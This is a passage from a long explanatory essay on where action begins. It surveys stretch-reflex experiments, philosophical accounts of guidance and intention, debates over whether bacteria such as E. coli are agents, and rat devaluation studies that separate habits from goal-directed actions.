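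Physiologists disagree about what to call such responses. *What do reflex and voluntary mean?* (Prochazka, Clarac and colleagues, 2000) records a debate in which five researchers fall into two camps. One camp equates voluntary behaviour with behaviour that is conscious and that the person can suppress. On this view, most everyday movements are neither purely reflex nor purely voluntary but are automatic programs that fall in between. The other camp thinks all behaviour consists of interactions between sensing and moving, and that the complexity of the interaction determines whether the behaviour is reflex or voluntary. Prochazka and colleagues write that, on this view, the class of reflexes will grow and the class of voluntary behaviours will shrink as neuroscience advances.

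Both views have problems. Consciousness and suppressibility can give opposite answers, as with the man who taps his fingers without noticing but can stop at once. The second view makes the label depend partly on how much scientists know, but explaining how a person chooses a route wouldn't make the choice any more like a blink. The terminology also remains unsettled. *Preparation duration shapes the goal-directed tuning of stretch reflex responses* (2025) describes the two early responses as involuntary, or at least under subconscious control.

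### One process or several

The main objection to inferring degrees of agency from a smooth range of behaviour is that separate mechanisms that overlap in time can produce a smooth range even if none of them is intermediate. If a village replaces its oil boilers with heat pumps over twenty years, the share of heat that comes from oil falls smoothly, but no house ever has a device halfway between the two. Similarly, muscle activity after a push might become more sensitive to the person's aims because a rigid process fades while a separate, flexible one takes over.

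Pruszynski, Kurtzer and Scott, in *Dissecting the long-latency reflex reveals two components*, worked out how to test for this. A person's goal could affect the long-latency response in two ways, by multiplying a single response or by adding a second one to it. These predict different results because a muscle that is already working gives a larger response than a relaxed one. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the response when letting go is 2 units in a relaxed muscle and 10 in a working one:

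| | Relaxed muscle | Working muscle |
|---|---|---|
| Letting go | 2 | 10 |
| Resisting, if the goal multiplies the response by 1.5 | 3 | 15 |
| Resisting, if the goal adds 4 units | 6 | 14 |

The experiment used visual targets instead of Hammond's instructions. People had to resist the push strongly to keep their hand inside a small target, but could give way and still stay inside a large one. Kurtzer reports that the small target increased the long-latency response by a nearly constant amount, however hard the muscle was already working. This fits an effect that adds to the response much better than one that multiplies it. Pruszynski, Kurtzer and Scott (2011) drew the conclusion stated in their title, *The long-latency reflex is composed of at least two functionally independent processes*.

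The added part may be a prepared movement that starts early. A very loud noise can trigger a planned movement about 70 milliseconds later, well under the normal reaction time. In another experiment that Kurtzer describes, people prepared an elbow movement to make when they heard a cue. On some trials, the experimenters surprised them with a loud noise or a push, and both produced a similar pattern of muscle activity in the long-latency period. On this reading, the pull in Hammond's experiment caused a reflex and also triggered the movement the subjects had agreed to make, and the recording shows the sum of the two.

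The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. Manning, Tolhurst and Bawa (2012), in *Proprioceptive reaction times and long-latency reflexes in humans*, still described it as unresolved whether the instruction changes the strength of the reflex or adds an early reaction on top. Kurtzer also warns against treating the long-latency response as a simple mixture of the short-latency and voluntary responses. The processes that make it up also share a part of the brain, and apparently many of the same cells. Pruszynski reports that in monkeys, neurons in the motor cortex first respond about 20 milliseconds after a push, regardless of the animal's goal. Goal-dependent activity appears there at about 40 milliseconds, and in the muscles at about 70.

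Some gradation may come from a single process. Crevecoeur and Kurtzer (2018), in *Long-latency reflexes for inter-effector coordination reflect a continuous state-feedback controller*, compared several designs for the system that coordinates different parts of the body after a disturbance. They concluded that one continuous controller fits the evidence better than several independent ones. They studied coordination rather than the effect of instructions, so their conclusion and the 2011 result could both be right.

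The most recent work makes the boundary at 50 milliseconds look less sharp. Torell, Rohlén and Dimitriou (2026), in *Temporal shift in task factor influence across the stretch reflex*, analysed two experiments, each with 16 participants. A robot handle pulled steadily one way, the other way or not at all, and a target lit up to show where the hand would have to go. Either 250 or 750 milliseconds later, the robot pushed the hand 3.5 centimetres towards the target or away from it. The researchers then estimated how strongly each of these factors affected seven muscles:

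- From 25 to 49 milliseconds, the steady load and the direction of the push mattered most.
- From 50 to 74 milliseconds, the direction of the push had the largest effect, and the direction of the target also mattered.
- From 75 to 99 milliseconds, the target mattered more, and the shoulder muscles also began to respond differently to near and far targets.

In one of the two experiments, the direction of the target had a small effect even in the first period. *Assistive Loading Promotes Goal-Directed Tuning of Stretch Reflex Gains* (2023) found a much clearer effect on the short-latency response, particularly when people had longer to prepare and an outside force had taken the load off the muscle. Planning a reach can apparently alter the most basic reflex in the arm, so the claim that intentions leave this response unchanged is too simple.

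The objection shows that smooth behaviour alone doesn't imply degrees of agency, but it doesn't establish a threshold. A gradualist could accept the two processes and say that a movement involves more agency when the flexible one contributes more. They would then need a reason to attribute the flexible process to the woman with the cup and the rigid one only to her spinal cord, and muscle recordings alone can't provide that reason.

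### Guidance by the agent

Harry Frankfurt tried to provide such a reason in his theory of action. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen. The movement has a purpose and adjusts to circumstances, but the person isn't doing it. According to Frankfurt, this is because a mechanism in the person guides the pupils, whereas in action the person guides the movement.

Frankfurt's spider example fits the same account. If a boy ties threads to the spider's legs and pulls them, the legs may move just as they do when it walks, but the spider isn't moving them. The two cases differ in what controls the legs at the time. Guidance in this sense doesn't require constant intervention. Frankfurt also describes a driver who coasts downhill, satisfied with the car's speed and direction, and never adjusts either. The driver is still guiding the car because he is ready to correct it if something goes wrong.

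Frankfurt's test therefore requires that something be ready to correct the movement if anything disturbs it, and that this something be the agent. The first requirement clearly comes in degrees, in more than one way. Responses differ in how many kinds of disturbance they can correct. The short-latency response mostly corrects the stretch of one muscle, the long-latency response corrects forces across several joints, and a voluntary response can correct almost any disturbance. Responses also differ in speed, and ranking these three by speed reverses the order. A gradualist about guidance therefore has the same difficulty as a gradualist about agency in ranking cases on a single scale.

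Kelley measures control in another way, by comparing two basketball players. One can make a free throw when she is tired or cold, indoors or outdoors. The other can choose to swish the ball or bounce it off the backboard or the rim, but only in very precise conditions. Both have a lot of control over the shot, the first because she would succeed in many circumstances and the second because she would succeed at many aims. The pupil resembles the first player, since it adjusts reliably to all sorts of lighting. It lacks the second player's ability, because a person who simply decided to have small pupils in the dark would still have large ones. The long-latency response has some of this second kind of control, since it changes with the person's aim, though it doesn't disappear when they try to let go.

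No amount of either kind settles the second part of Frankfurt's test. Kelley imagines a patient who intends to kick her leg. A mind-reading doctor notices her intention and, wanting to help, taps her knee at once, and he is skilled enough to do this even if something gets in his way. Her intention very reliably causes her leg to move just as she intended, but the doctor controls the kick. If she had knowingly used the doctor to move her leg, both of them would have controlled it. Kelley also requires that the aim behind a movement belong to the mover and not just to one of their subsystems. An unconscious representation in the motor system can count if it serves one of the person's conscious aims.

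This gives an attractive account of the push on the arm. When the woman wants to keep her cup steady, a long-latency correction serves her aim, so it is plausibly part of what she does. If she had agreed to let go, any remaining response would work against her aim and would only happen in her. But Kelley leaves open what makes an aim a person's own, which is much the same question as what makes guidance the agent's own.

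### The idle tongue

Idle movements are also hard to classify because they seem to have no aim. The philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy describes someone who notices that their tongue has been moving around in their mouth. They didn't mean to move it, had no reason to and were unaware of doing so. O'Shaughnessy nevertheless counts this as a sub-intentional act. If he is right, Davidson was wrong to require that every action be intentional under some description.

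The case for O'Shaughnessy rests on what happens when the person notices the movement. Someone who notices a twitch in their eyelid can only wait for it to pass, but someone who notices their tongue moving stops. This shows that the person can take control of the tongue, but not that they were controlling it before they noticed. People can also hold their breath, yet few would conclude that every breath they take in their sleep is an action. A defender of O'Shaughnessy might reply that breathing has its own automatic mechanism, while only the person seems able to move the tongue. That argument is weak, since the motor system could have small automatic routines for tongues too.

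Frankfurt's test doesn't help much with idle tongue movements because it is hard to say what would count as a disturbance. If a crumb gets in the way, the tongue might go around it or push it around. Neither is a correction, because the tongue had no intended path. Kelley's requirement of an aim has a similar result. Perhaps the motor system represents each small movement before making it, but no conscious aim makes those representations the person's own. Idle tongue movements are therefore a problem both for views that require guidance and for views that require an intention. One could deny that these movements are acts, but then finger-tapping probably isn't an act either.

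### Rigato's seven rows

Rigato's table, with its line at the agent's own intention, lists what each kind of behaviour involves besides a bodily movement:

| Type | What else is present | Examples | Can the person stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zombie-like behaviour | Nothing | Anarchic hand; absent-minded acts | No |
| Alienated behaviour | Awareness; an implanted intention | Utilisation behaviour; hypnosis | No |
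| Reactive behaviour | Awareness | Tics without warning; a nervous trigger finger | No |
| Purposive behaviour | Awareness; an inner drive | Tics after an urge; addiction; kleptomania; rage | With effort |
| **The agent's own intention enters** | | | |
| Spontaneous action | Awareness; a standing intention | Making breakfast; holding back a rude remark | Easily |
| Action on the spot | Awareness; an intention; a fast decision | Picking a pair of socks | Easily |
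| Deliberative action | Awareness; an intention; a decision; deliberation | Choosing a road to avoid traffic | Easily |

Utilisation behaviour, in the second row, can follow damage to the frontal lobes and leads patients to use whatever they see. If they are wearing glasses and someone shows them a second pair, they put it on over the first. They don't find this strange at the time, and explain that it seemed the natural thing to do. Rigato regards the intention as implanted by the injury, much as hypnosis might implant one. In the third row, someone who wants to shoot a person becomes so nervous that their finger twitches and fires the gun before they have decided to shoot.

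In Tourette's syndrome, some tics come without warning and are reactive. Many patients learn to feel a tic coming and can hold it back for a while, with difficulty. If they let it out, the behaviour is purposive, and if they suppress it, the suppression is an action. Rigato calls the released tic a hybrid because the patient voluntarily stops holding it back and it then comes out involuntarily. The blend objection applies almost unchanged here. By Rigato's own description, a released tic has one voluntary part and one involuntary part, even though it may look like something halfway between a twitch and an action.

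Rigato defends people's reports of how their behaviour feels as fallible but real evidence, though these reports don't seem to determine where she draws the line. She places patients with utilisation behaviour below it even though they accept what they do as their own, and she does the same with people who regard their tics as part of who they are. Her placement of these cases depends on whether the person formed the intention and could change course in response to reasons. That is a reasonable criterion for action, but it makes the table less of a discovery about experience than it first appears.

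The lowest row is also a problem. According to the table, people can't stop behaviour of this kind, but the man who comes in from the bins and puts his keys in an odd place would surely stop if someone called his name. Idle tapping and O'Shaughnessy's tongue don't fit any row. Their levels of awareness and intention would put them at the bottom, with the anarchic hand, but the person can stop them as easily as a routine. Rigato's rows form a single ordering only if awareness, intention and the ability to stop increase together.

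The exact position of the line is also open to dispute. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to let his partner fall and is so unnerved by the thought that his hand shakes and he drops him. Rigato classes this as reactive behaviour, and therefore not as an action. Kelley thinks the climber has a small degree of control over the drop, and that whether it counts as an action depends on how much control one decides is enough. On Kelley's view, a yes-or-no judgement about control always assumes a threshold, but the movement of the climber's hand doesn't show where to set it.

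### What belongs to the whole person

Hyman thinks an action is the causing of a change, so even cyanide acts when it poisons someone. He distinguishes a whole person's actions from those of their parts by requiring that the motor and cognitive systems work together, without appealing to intention. He treats spiders similarly. When a spider spins a web or catches prey, its senses and motor system work together, so the resulting movements can be attributed to the whole animal.

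Bianchi's example of mental arithmetic, which even a completely paralysed person could do, suggests that this condition excludes too much. Dropping the requirement that the motor system take part would include far too much. For example, the visual system combines a colour and a shape into the appearance of one object, and nobody thinks of this as something they do. Bianchi thinks even Hyman's original version includes too much. When someone sees a snake, the cognitive and motor systems work together to prepare the body to run or fight, but the fear comes over the person and is not their action.

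Bianchi therefore requires that a person's executive functions, which together make up the executive system, integrate the work of the other systems. Many of these processes are unconscious. A boxer may duck without planning or even noticing it, but these processes still track the opponent, shut out crowd noise and suppress the reflex to close the eyes. The knee jerk involves no such processes, so it isn't an action of the whole person.

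This is a clear improvement on Hyman's version, but the experiments with pushed arms make it harder to apply. Bianchi wants to include the unconscious adjustments that keep people balanced. Some of these are long-latency responses, which come from the spinal cord, brainstem and motor cortex within a tenth of a second, and the executive system probably does little in that time. It could have an effect beforehand, when the woman with the cup resolves to hold it steady. If such preparation is enough, her long-latency response is partly hers. But a short-latency response that has changed because she was about to reach for something is then also partly hers, to a smaller extent, and anyone would call that a reflex. If preparation is not enough, Bianchi may have to exclude many of the adjustments he wanted to include.

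He also accepts that skilled and habitual actions mix executive and automatic processes. He therefore needs to specify how much executive involvement is enough, or explain why any amount will do. A line based on whose guidance a movement is under may be as blurred as one based on how much guidance there is, though that doesn't make his criterion a bad one.

The spider presents a different difficulty, because Bianchi limits his account to agents with an executive system or something that does the same job. He cites good evidence for one in mammals, crocodilians and some birds, but makes no such claim for spiders. If spiders have neither, executive control can't be what distinguishes a spider that walks from one whose legs a boy is pulling. Hyman could still say that the walking spider's senses and muscles are working together for its own ends, provided that it has ends.

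## Goals of an organism's own, from bacteria to animals

Hyman can count a spider's walking as its own doing only if the spider has goals. Spiders are fairly complex, so people looking for the minimum needed to have a goal often start with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which swims towards sugar. Hardly anyone thinks the bacterium intends to reach the sugar, so anyone who calls it an agent and says exactly what qualifies it holds a threshold view, with the threshold set far below intention.

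### How a bacterium finds sugar

*E. coli* is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and swims by rotating several thin filaments called flagella. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run that lasts about a second. When some of them reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second. The cell cannot steer, and after each tumble it sets off in a more or less random direction.

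Receptor proteins in the bacterium's membrane detect the sugar. The cell compares the concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago, rather than comparing its front with its back. More sugar at the receptors quickly reduces a signal that makes the flagella reverse, so the cell tumbles less. A slower chemical change in the receptors cancels this effect, and because it lags behind, it works as a short memory. The cell therefore tumbles less often than usual while the concentration is rising, but returns to its usual rate when the concentration is steady, even at a high level.

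Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bacterium swims at 20 micrometres a second. Half its runs happen to go up the sugar gradient and last 1.5 seconds, and the other half go down it and last 1 second. It gains 30 micrometres on each upward run and loses 20 on each downward one. The bacterium never turns towards the sugar, but every two runs bring it 10 micrometres closer on average, which is five times its own length.

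A bacterium doesn't need any idea of space to follow a gradient. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde point out in *Defining Agency* (2009) that the gradient exists only for an observer. The bacterium has access to only one quantity, which goes up and down as its flagella turn.

### Three lines below intention

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde nevertheless think the bacterium is an agent. They set three conditions for agency, which they take to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient.

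An agent must be an individual, meaning that it marks itself off from its surroundings without an observer's help. A cell does this because its chemical reactions sustain each other and build the membrane that holds them together. A gas in a container is not an individual in this sense, because the container sets its boundary.

An agent must also be the source of its interaction with its surroundings. This is hard to define, so Barandiaran and colleagues settle for a weaker requirement, that an agent change the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other. A diver does this by jumping into the sea, and a gliding bird does it by moving a wing slightly. If the source had to supply the energy, the gliding bird wouldn't qualify, since the wind supplies most of it. Statistical measures of what influences what don't help much either, because someone diving into the sea and someone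 falling off a cliff move almost identically once they are in the air.

Finally, an agent must regulate the interaction according to a norm that it generates itself. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and is the source of their tremor, but the tremor doesn't serve any norm of theirs. A norm in this sense is something a system can fail to meet. The law of gravity isn't a norm for planets, because they can't fail to obey it. A bacterium can fail to find food, and if it fails for long enough it dies. The norm comes from what the bacterium needs to stay alive.

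An interaction can also meet an organism's norms without the organism producing it. When a cat warms her kitten, she keeps the kitten's temperature where it needs to be, which meets one of the kitten's norms. But the mother is doing the warming, so the kitten isn't the agent.

The bacterium passes all three tests, with a qualification. Barandiaran and colleagues classify "metabolic-dependent chemotaxis" as agency, meaning swimming that depends on what the chemical does for the cell's metabolism, but not all bacterial swimming is like this. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swim towards some chemicals they can't use and ignore others that they use readily. If the receptors and flagella worked the same way regardless of the state of the rest of the cell, the swimming would look a lot like a reflex. Barandiaran and colleagues list reflex-like mechanisms, which are useful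 but work independently of the rest of the organism, among the problems their definition leaves open.

However, *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé, 2024) cites work by Potter and Mitchell according to which the cell's metabolic state constantly modulates the pathway from receptors to flagella. So *E. coli* probably meets the condition, but how far its own needs regulate its swimming looks like a matter of degree. This doesn't rule out a threshold, though it probably makes this one less sharp.

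The same conditions excluded the robots of 2009. Screws held a robot together, and people counted it as one thing because that was useful to them. Its designers set the standard it had to meet, such as a score to maximise, and in most cases its behaviour didn't affect whether it continued to exist. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't treat a system that only satisfies norms from outside as a model of agency. They don't rule out artificial agents in principle. They think being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and suggest that a robot might one day have self-sustaining habits, with norms that come from maintaining them.

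The philosopher Tyler Burge draws a different line in *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009). He requires coordinated behaviour by the whole organism, not just by one of its parts, but the organism doesn't have to perceive anything or represent a goal. A paramecium, a single-celled creature that swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface, therefore qualifies, while a stomach digesting food does not. Burge wants to leave bacteria out, but it isn't obvious how this condition does so, because a bacterium swimming forward moves as a whole and its flagella have to work together. Excluding bacteria because they can't steer would make directed movement a requirement, so coordination would no longer be enough.

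Helen Steward sets a higher threshold for agency in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012). She thinks an agent must have some simple mentality, such as wanting, perceiving and trying, and must settle what its body does. In her sense, an agent settles something by deciding a matter that was open until then. If earlier events had already fixed whether a cat would jump onto a wall, the cat would settle nothing by jumping. Steward therefore holds that there could be no agents in a world where the past determines everything.

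A bacterium presumably has no wants, so it fails this test. The direction it will face after a tumble is open beforehand, but random knocks determine that direction, so the bacterium doesn't settle where it goes. Cats and crows pass easily. Very simple animals such as worms are harder to place, because it's unclear whether they try to do anything.

The three accounts are designed to separate different things, so a gradualist would be too quick to conclude from their three different lines that there is no line to find. Barandiaran and colleagues ask how a system that regulates itself differs from one that outside forces push around. Burge separates an organism's behaviour from what goes on in its parts, and Steward asks when something is up to the animal. Each of these questions could easily have a definite answer, with no reason for the answers to coincide.

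### Graded accounts in biology

In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea argue that agency comes in degrees. They start from a theory that something is goal-directed if a larger field guides it so that it recovers its course after a disturbance and finds that course from various starting points. For example, a dung beetle leaving a dung pile steers by the polarised light in the sky. When experimenters fitted beetles with small shields that hid the sky, they could no longer find their way from the pile.

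But guidance from outside isn't agency. A rip current can guide a swimmer out to sea, whereas a swimmer who heads out to get away from noisy children is acting, because the guidance comes mainly from within. Wants guide motor centres in the brain, which guide the muscles. Something generally has more agency the more levels of internal guidance it has, and the more such systems it has side by side. A rock falling down a well has next to none, a bacterium has a little, a beetle has more and a person has far more. A hurricane also has some, because its rotating air shapes the eye and the wall of cloud around it.

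Babcock and McShea think that when the bacterium is in a gradient, the sugar partly controls where it goes. Away from any gradient, only the bacterium's own structure does. They therefore reach the strange conclusion that the bacterium has more agency when it is wandering aimlessly, even if it then starves, and that the beetle likewise gains agency when it can't see the sky. They are happy with this result because they think organisms do best when they give up some of their agency to their surroundings.

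Babcock and McShea's own example of the swimmers suggests a different conclusion. The children's noise is outside the swimmer, just as the sugar is outside the bacterium, and it makes a difference only because the swimmer wants some peace. Sugar affects the bacterium through receptors and motors that respond to it, rather than by pushing the bacterium along as a current would. So the bacterium in a gradient is much more like the swimmer avoiding the noise than the one caught in the current. Babcock and McShea seem to combine two quantities. One is how much machinery for controlling itself an organism has, which is the same in and out of the gradient. The other is how little its surroundings are influencing it at the moment. The first is a plausible measure of agency, but the second would give Dung's robot a higher score for moving at random.

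Rosslenbroich and colleagues prefer levels to a continuous quantity. They distinguish five:

1. Keeping the processes of life going, such as metabolism and the repair of DNA.
2. Growing and maturing.
3. Directed behaviour, including reflexes and instincts, in which the goal is part of the response itself.
4. Flexible behaviour, in which an animal can choose between ways of reaching a goal and give up if there are too many obstacles.
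5. Pursuing a goal conceived in advance and held in mind apart from the present situation.

Bacteria are mostly at levels 1 and 3, though Rosslenbroich and colleagues credit them with a primitive kind of decision-making. A hunting lion is at level 4. It adjusts its approach as the prey moves, but when it has eaten well, it doesn't plan a hunt for the day after tomorrow. People routinely plan ahead like this, and chimpanzees, ravens and parrots may do so to some extent.

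Rosslenbroich and colleagues say that levels 3 to 5 shade into each other and that it's often hard to tell which one a behaviour belongs to. But theirs is still a threshold view, with a sharp line at life and several grades of agency above it. "There is no life without agency", they write, and they define agency as an activity of organisms, so hurricanes have none. They also count a blink as agency, at level 3. Presumably they mean only that a living thing was active, not that the man at breakfast blinked on purpose.

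*Is Life Just Different?* (2026), an essay by the science writer Philip Ball in Quanta Magazine, includes a more direct objection to thresholds. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell tells Ball that people tend to treat definitions of agency as fixed criteria and use them to sort things "in an all-or-none fashion", but he doesn't think agency is that kind of phenomenon. His colleague Henry Potter would like researchers to develop ways of measuring agency's different dimensions.

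Mitchell's worry, like Dung's complaint that yes-or-no verdicts leave out too much, is a reason to do more than apply a threshold, but it gives little reason to doubt that one exists. Mitchell says that all living organisms can act as causes in their own right, which suggests that he too sees something important happening at or near the beginning of life. Barandiaran and colleagues offer their definition as a proposal that later findings may force them to revise. They also allow that norms can be stronger or weaker, and describe both gradual growth and qualitative transitions between bacteria and humans.

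### Four concepts of an agent

With verdicts as far apart as these, it's natural to suspect that people are using the word "agent" for different things. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, distinguishes four concepts of an agent, which come from different fields:

| Concept | What it takes | Is the bacterium one? | Another example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal agent | Doing something, where the immediate cause is internal | Yes | A beating heart |
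| Intelligent agent (from AI) | Sensing the surroundings and changing behaviour in response | Yes | A thermostat |
| Rational agent (from economics) | Choosing so consistently that it behaves as if it were maximising something | Unclear | A shopper with consistent preferences |
| Intentional agent (from philosophy) | Acting because of beliefs, desires and intentions | No | A driver choosing a route |

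Much of the argument over whether agency starts with bacteria or with people seems to be about the word "agency". A good way to test this is to describe a bacterium without using the word and see what disagreement is left. A philosopher who thinks that only intentional agents are agents and a biologist who thinks that all organisms are can both accept that the bacterium's movements come from inside it, that it responds to changes in sugar, and that it has no beliefs. They may then have nothing left to disagree about except whether to call it an agent.

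Some disagreements remain even with the test. Rosslenbroich and colleagues reject the verdict on the kitten. They say that it likes the warmth and could leave, at least if it isn't too small, so staying is something it does. Observing kittens would show whether one of a given age could leave.

A thermostat is an intelligent agent by Okasha's definition, because it senses the temperature and responds. Barandiaran and colleagues would exclude it because someone else chose the temperature it maintains. Their objection requires a distinction between having a goal and serving one, which none of the four concepts provides. Okasha points out that an immune system is also flexible and goal-directed, so these properties can't distinguish a whole organism from its parts. He suggests that the missing property is autonomy.

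The philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio hold a view close to that of Barandiaran and colleagues. Babcock and McShea expect them to deny that the wandering bacterium's aimless swimming is agency, because it isn't helping the bacterium maintain itself. In this dispute, though, both sides agree about what the bacterium is doing. Both could say that it is freer from outside guidance and less successful at feeding itself, and it's hard to see what further fact they would be arguing about.

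### Whether agency in all organisms explains anything

In *Biological agency* (2025), James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argue that attributing agency to every organism explains nothing that biology doesn't already explain. Natural selection explains why organisms tend towards certain outcomes, and physical mechanisms explain how they get there. In the case of *E. coli*, ancestors that tumbled less when the sugar was increasing presumably found more food and left more descendants, and the receptors and flagella explain how the bacterium moves towards sugar. Adding that it swims up the gradient because it is an agent with the goal of feeding doesn't suggest what to test next.

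DiFrisco and Gawne also doubt that behaviour can show what an organism's goal is. Animals tend towards death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, but nobody thinks death is their goal. This is a serious problem for accounts like Babcock and McShea's, which define goal-directedness by such patterns and accept that a falling rock has a little of it. DiFrisco and Gawne reserve agency for humans and perhaps other animals with complex nervous systems. They also reject gradualism, comparing agency to flight, which the wingless ancestors of birds did not have even to a small degree.

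Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, replies that DiFrisco and Gawne make a category error by treating agency as a rival explanation to mechanisms and natural selection. In Ball's view, agency is one of the things that mechanisms and natural selection have to explain, like photosynthesis. Biologists keep the word "photosynthesis" even though they could talk about light absorption and electron transfer instead. Ball adds that natural selection explains why hares run from foxes but not why this hare turned left, which depends on factors like the terrain, how tired it is and how close the fox has come. A theory of agency would describe how organisms combine such information. On gradualism, Ball thinks DiFrisco and Gawne exclude simple organisms merely by choosing a definition that requires conscious deliberation.

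This is a good answer to the charge that agency competes with ordinary explanations, but it doesn't yet show that agency is a useful category. "Photosynthesis" is a useful word because much the same chemistry occurs in oaks and seaweed. A hare's brain and a bacterium's receptors have very little machinery in common, so a theory covering both would have to find some other similarity. In Quanta Magazine, Ball concedes that nothing like a proper theory of agency currently exists. The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work DiFrisco and Gawne criticise, replies there that they have misunderstood it. She considers agency a physical outcome of natural processes, with no conscious desire involved, and its presence across the living world a hypothesis that biologists can test.

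Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, proposes a similarity between how a cheetah and an amoeba hunt. A cheetah chasing a gazelle would have turned left if the gazelle had jumped left, and right if it had jumped right. An amoeba hunting paramecia shows much the same pattern, though it follows chemical traces and engulfs its prey. Each hunter does what catching its prey requires, and would have done something else if the circumstances had required it. Fulda thinks an explanation in terms of goals captures this pattern, while a description of either mechanism would miss it. He also distinguishes these goals, which belong to the organism, from those of a guided missile, which come from its designer.

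Explanations that appeal to goals may be useful even to people who don't accept that organisms really have them. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) say that such explanations can be shorter and easier to work with than step-by-step ones, and can suggest hypotheses about how something functions, though they risk leaving things out.

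Fulda's approach makes goals more testable than DiFrisco and Gawne allow. If a bacterium's goal is food, it should swim towards whatever feeds it and stop swimming towards a chemical that doesn't. Adler's 1969 experiments in effect tested this, and the results were mixed at best, since some useless chemicals attracted the bacteria and some nutritious ones did not. Judging by what it would do in different circumstances, the bacterium's goal seems closer to getting more of what its receptors detect than to getting food. Natural selection would explain why the two usually go together.

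A defender of bacterial agency can reply that agents are often fooled. A fox that chases a decoy still has the goal of catching a hare. But the fox can correct itself, and after biting into a few decoys it will probably leave them alone. This is one reason some philosophers and psychologists think that a system has goals of its own only if it can learn from the results of its actions.

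## Habits and actions chosen for their outcomes

A fox that ignores decoys after biting a few may have learned that they aren't food, and may now leave them alone because it wants food. Or each failed bite may have weakened its tendency to run at things of that shape, without teaching it anything about what running at them leads to. The fox would behave the same way in both cases, but psychologists have a test, developed on rats pressing levers, that can often tell them apart.

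### The devaluation test

A hungry rat that gets a pellet for pressing a lever soon presses it often. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, count the pressing as goal-directed if it depends on a belief that pressing produces pellets and a desire for pellets. Edward Thorndike, an early American psychologist, proposed a simpler explanation, in which a reward strengthens the link between a situation and whatever the animal did in it. A rat in a familiar box could then press without expecting anything. Both explanations predict that rewarded rats will press more, so watching rats learn doesn't show which explanation is right.

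In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported an experiment that did help:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for pellets. Some earned sugar pellets and others grain pellets, and every rat also got the other kind free.
2. The experimenters removed the lever. They repeatedly let each rat eat one kind of pellet and then made it ill, until it refused that kind. For some rats this was the kind they had earned, and for others it was the free kind.
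3. The experimenters put the lever back and counted presses, but gave no more food.

Rats that had come to dislike the pellets they earned by pressing a lever pressed less than rats that had come to dislike the free pellets. Every rat had felt ill and disliked one kind of pellet, so the difference presumably came from what the rats knew about which pellets the lever produced.

The last step must be run without food because, if pressing produced the nasty pellets, the rats could learn during the test that it now had bad results, and that would weaken even a habit of Thorndike's kind. Without food, a rat has to combine two facts it learned separately in order to press less, namely that pressing produces these pellets and that these pellets are disgusting. Reduced pressing therefore indicates goal-directed control. Thorndike's link connects the box to the pressing and contains nothing about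 pellets, so it stays just as strong when the rat comes to dislike them. Psychologists therefore treat undiminished pressing as a sign of habit.

### How much practice makes a habit

The rats of 1981 had little training. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, reports that they earned about 100 pellets each, the first 50 at one per press and the rest at about one per nine presses. Adams compared longer and shorter training in 1982. In each experiment he made some of the rats averse to the food they had worked for and compared them with rats that still liked it:

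| What Adams varied | Training | Did rats that had gone off the food press less? |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 100 pellets, one per press | Yes |
| Amount | 500 pellets, one per press | No |
| Spacing | 100 pellets for about 500 presses, over 2 days | Yes |
| Spacing | The same, over 10 days | No |
| Familiarity with the food | 100 pellets earned | Yes |
| Familiarity with the food | 500 pellets earned | No |
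| Familiarity with the food | 100 pellets earned, and hundreds more free | No |

The first comparison is the classic evidence that actions turn into habits with practice. The heavily trained rats had certainly come to dislike the food, because they too pressed less once the lever produced it again. But the other comparisons suggest that "practice" is the wrong word. Rats that pressed about 500 times in two days stayed goal-directed, so the number of presses can't be the whole explanation. The rats in the last row had earned no more pellets than the goal-directed group above them, but they had eaten many more.

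Whether a rat's pressing becomes a habit also depends on the rule for delivering food. Suppose the first rule gives a rat a pellet for every ten presses on average. If the rat speeds up from 10 presses a minute to 20, it gets two pellets a minute instead of one. Under the second rule, a pellet becomes available about once a minute and the next press delivers it, so the rat gets about one pellet a minute at either speed. In 1983 Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found that rats trained under the first rule were sensitive to devaluation and rats trained under the second were not, even when the two groups got the same number of pellets per press or per minute. Perez and Dickinson think a rat learns that its pressing affects how much food it gets by getting more food when it presses more. Once its pressing is steady, it gets little evidence of this, which may be why long training produces habits.

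Behaviour can also remain goal-directed after a very large amount of training. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes rats that could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was playing. After roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, they still pressed less if they no longer wanted the pellets, although about 360 can be enough to form a habit when there is no tone. They had earned food during only half of the tones. When the experimenters ensured that rats earned at least one pellet during every tone, the rats formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to their behaviour when its reward is predictable.

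Threshold theorists won't find in these results a fixed number of repetitions at which action turns into habit. But the results don't establish that each rat changes gradually either, since a group's average would also change smoothly if each rat switched suddenly at a different point.

A rat that presses a lever out of habit apparently still knows what the lever is for but doesn't use that knowledge. According to Nelson, rats with damage to the outer part of the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, remain sensitive to devaluation after training that normally produces habits. Damage to the inner part makes rats insensitive even early in training. When Coutureau and Killcross temporarily shut down an area of the frontal cortex in overtrained rats, the rats became sensitive again. Bouton reports that a change of surroundings can have the same effect.

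### When a failed test is not a habit

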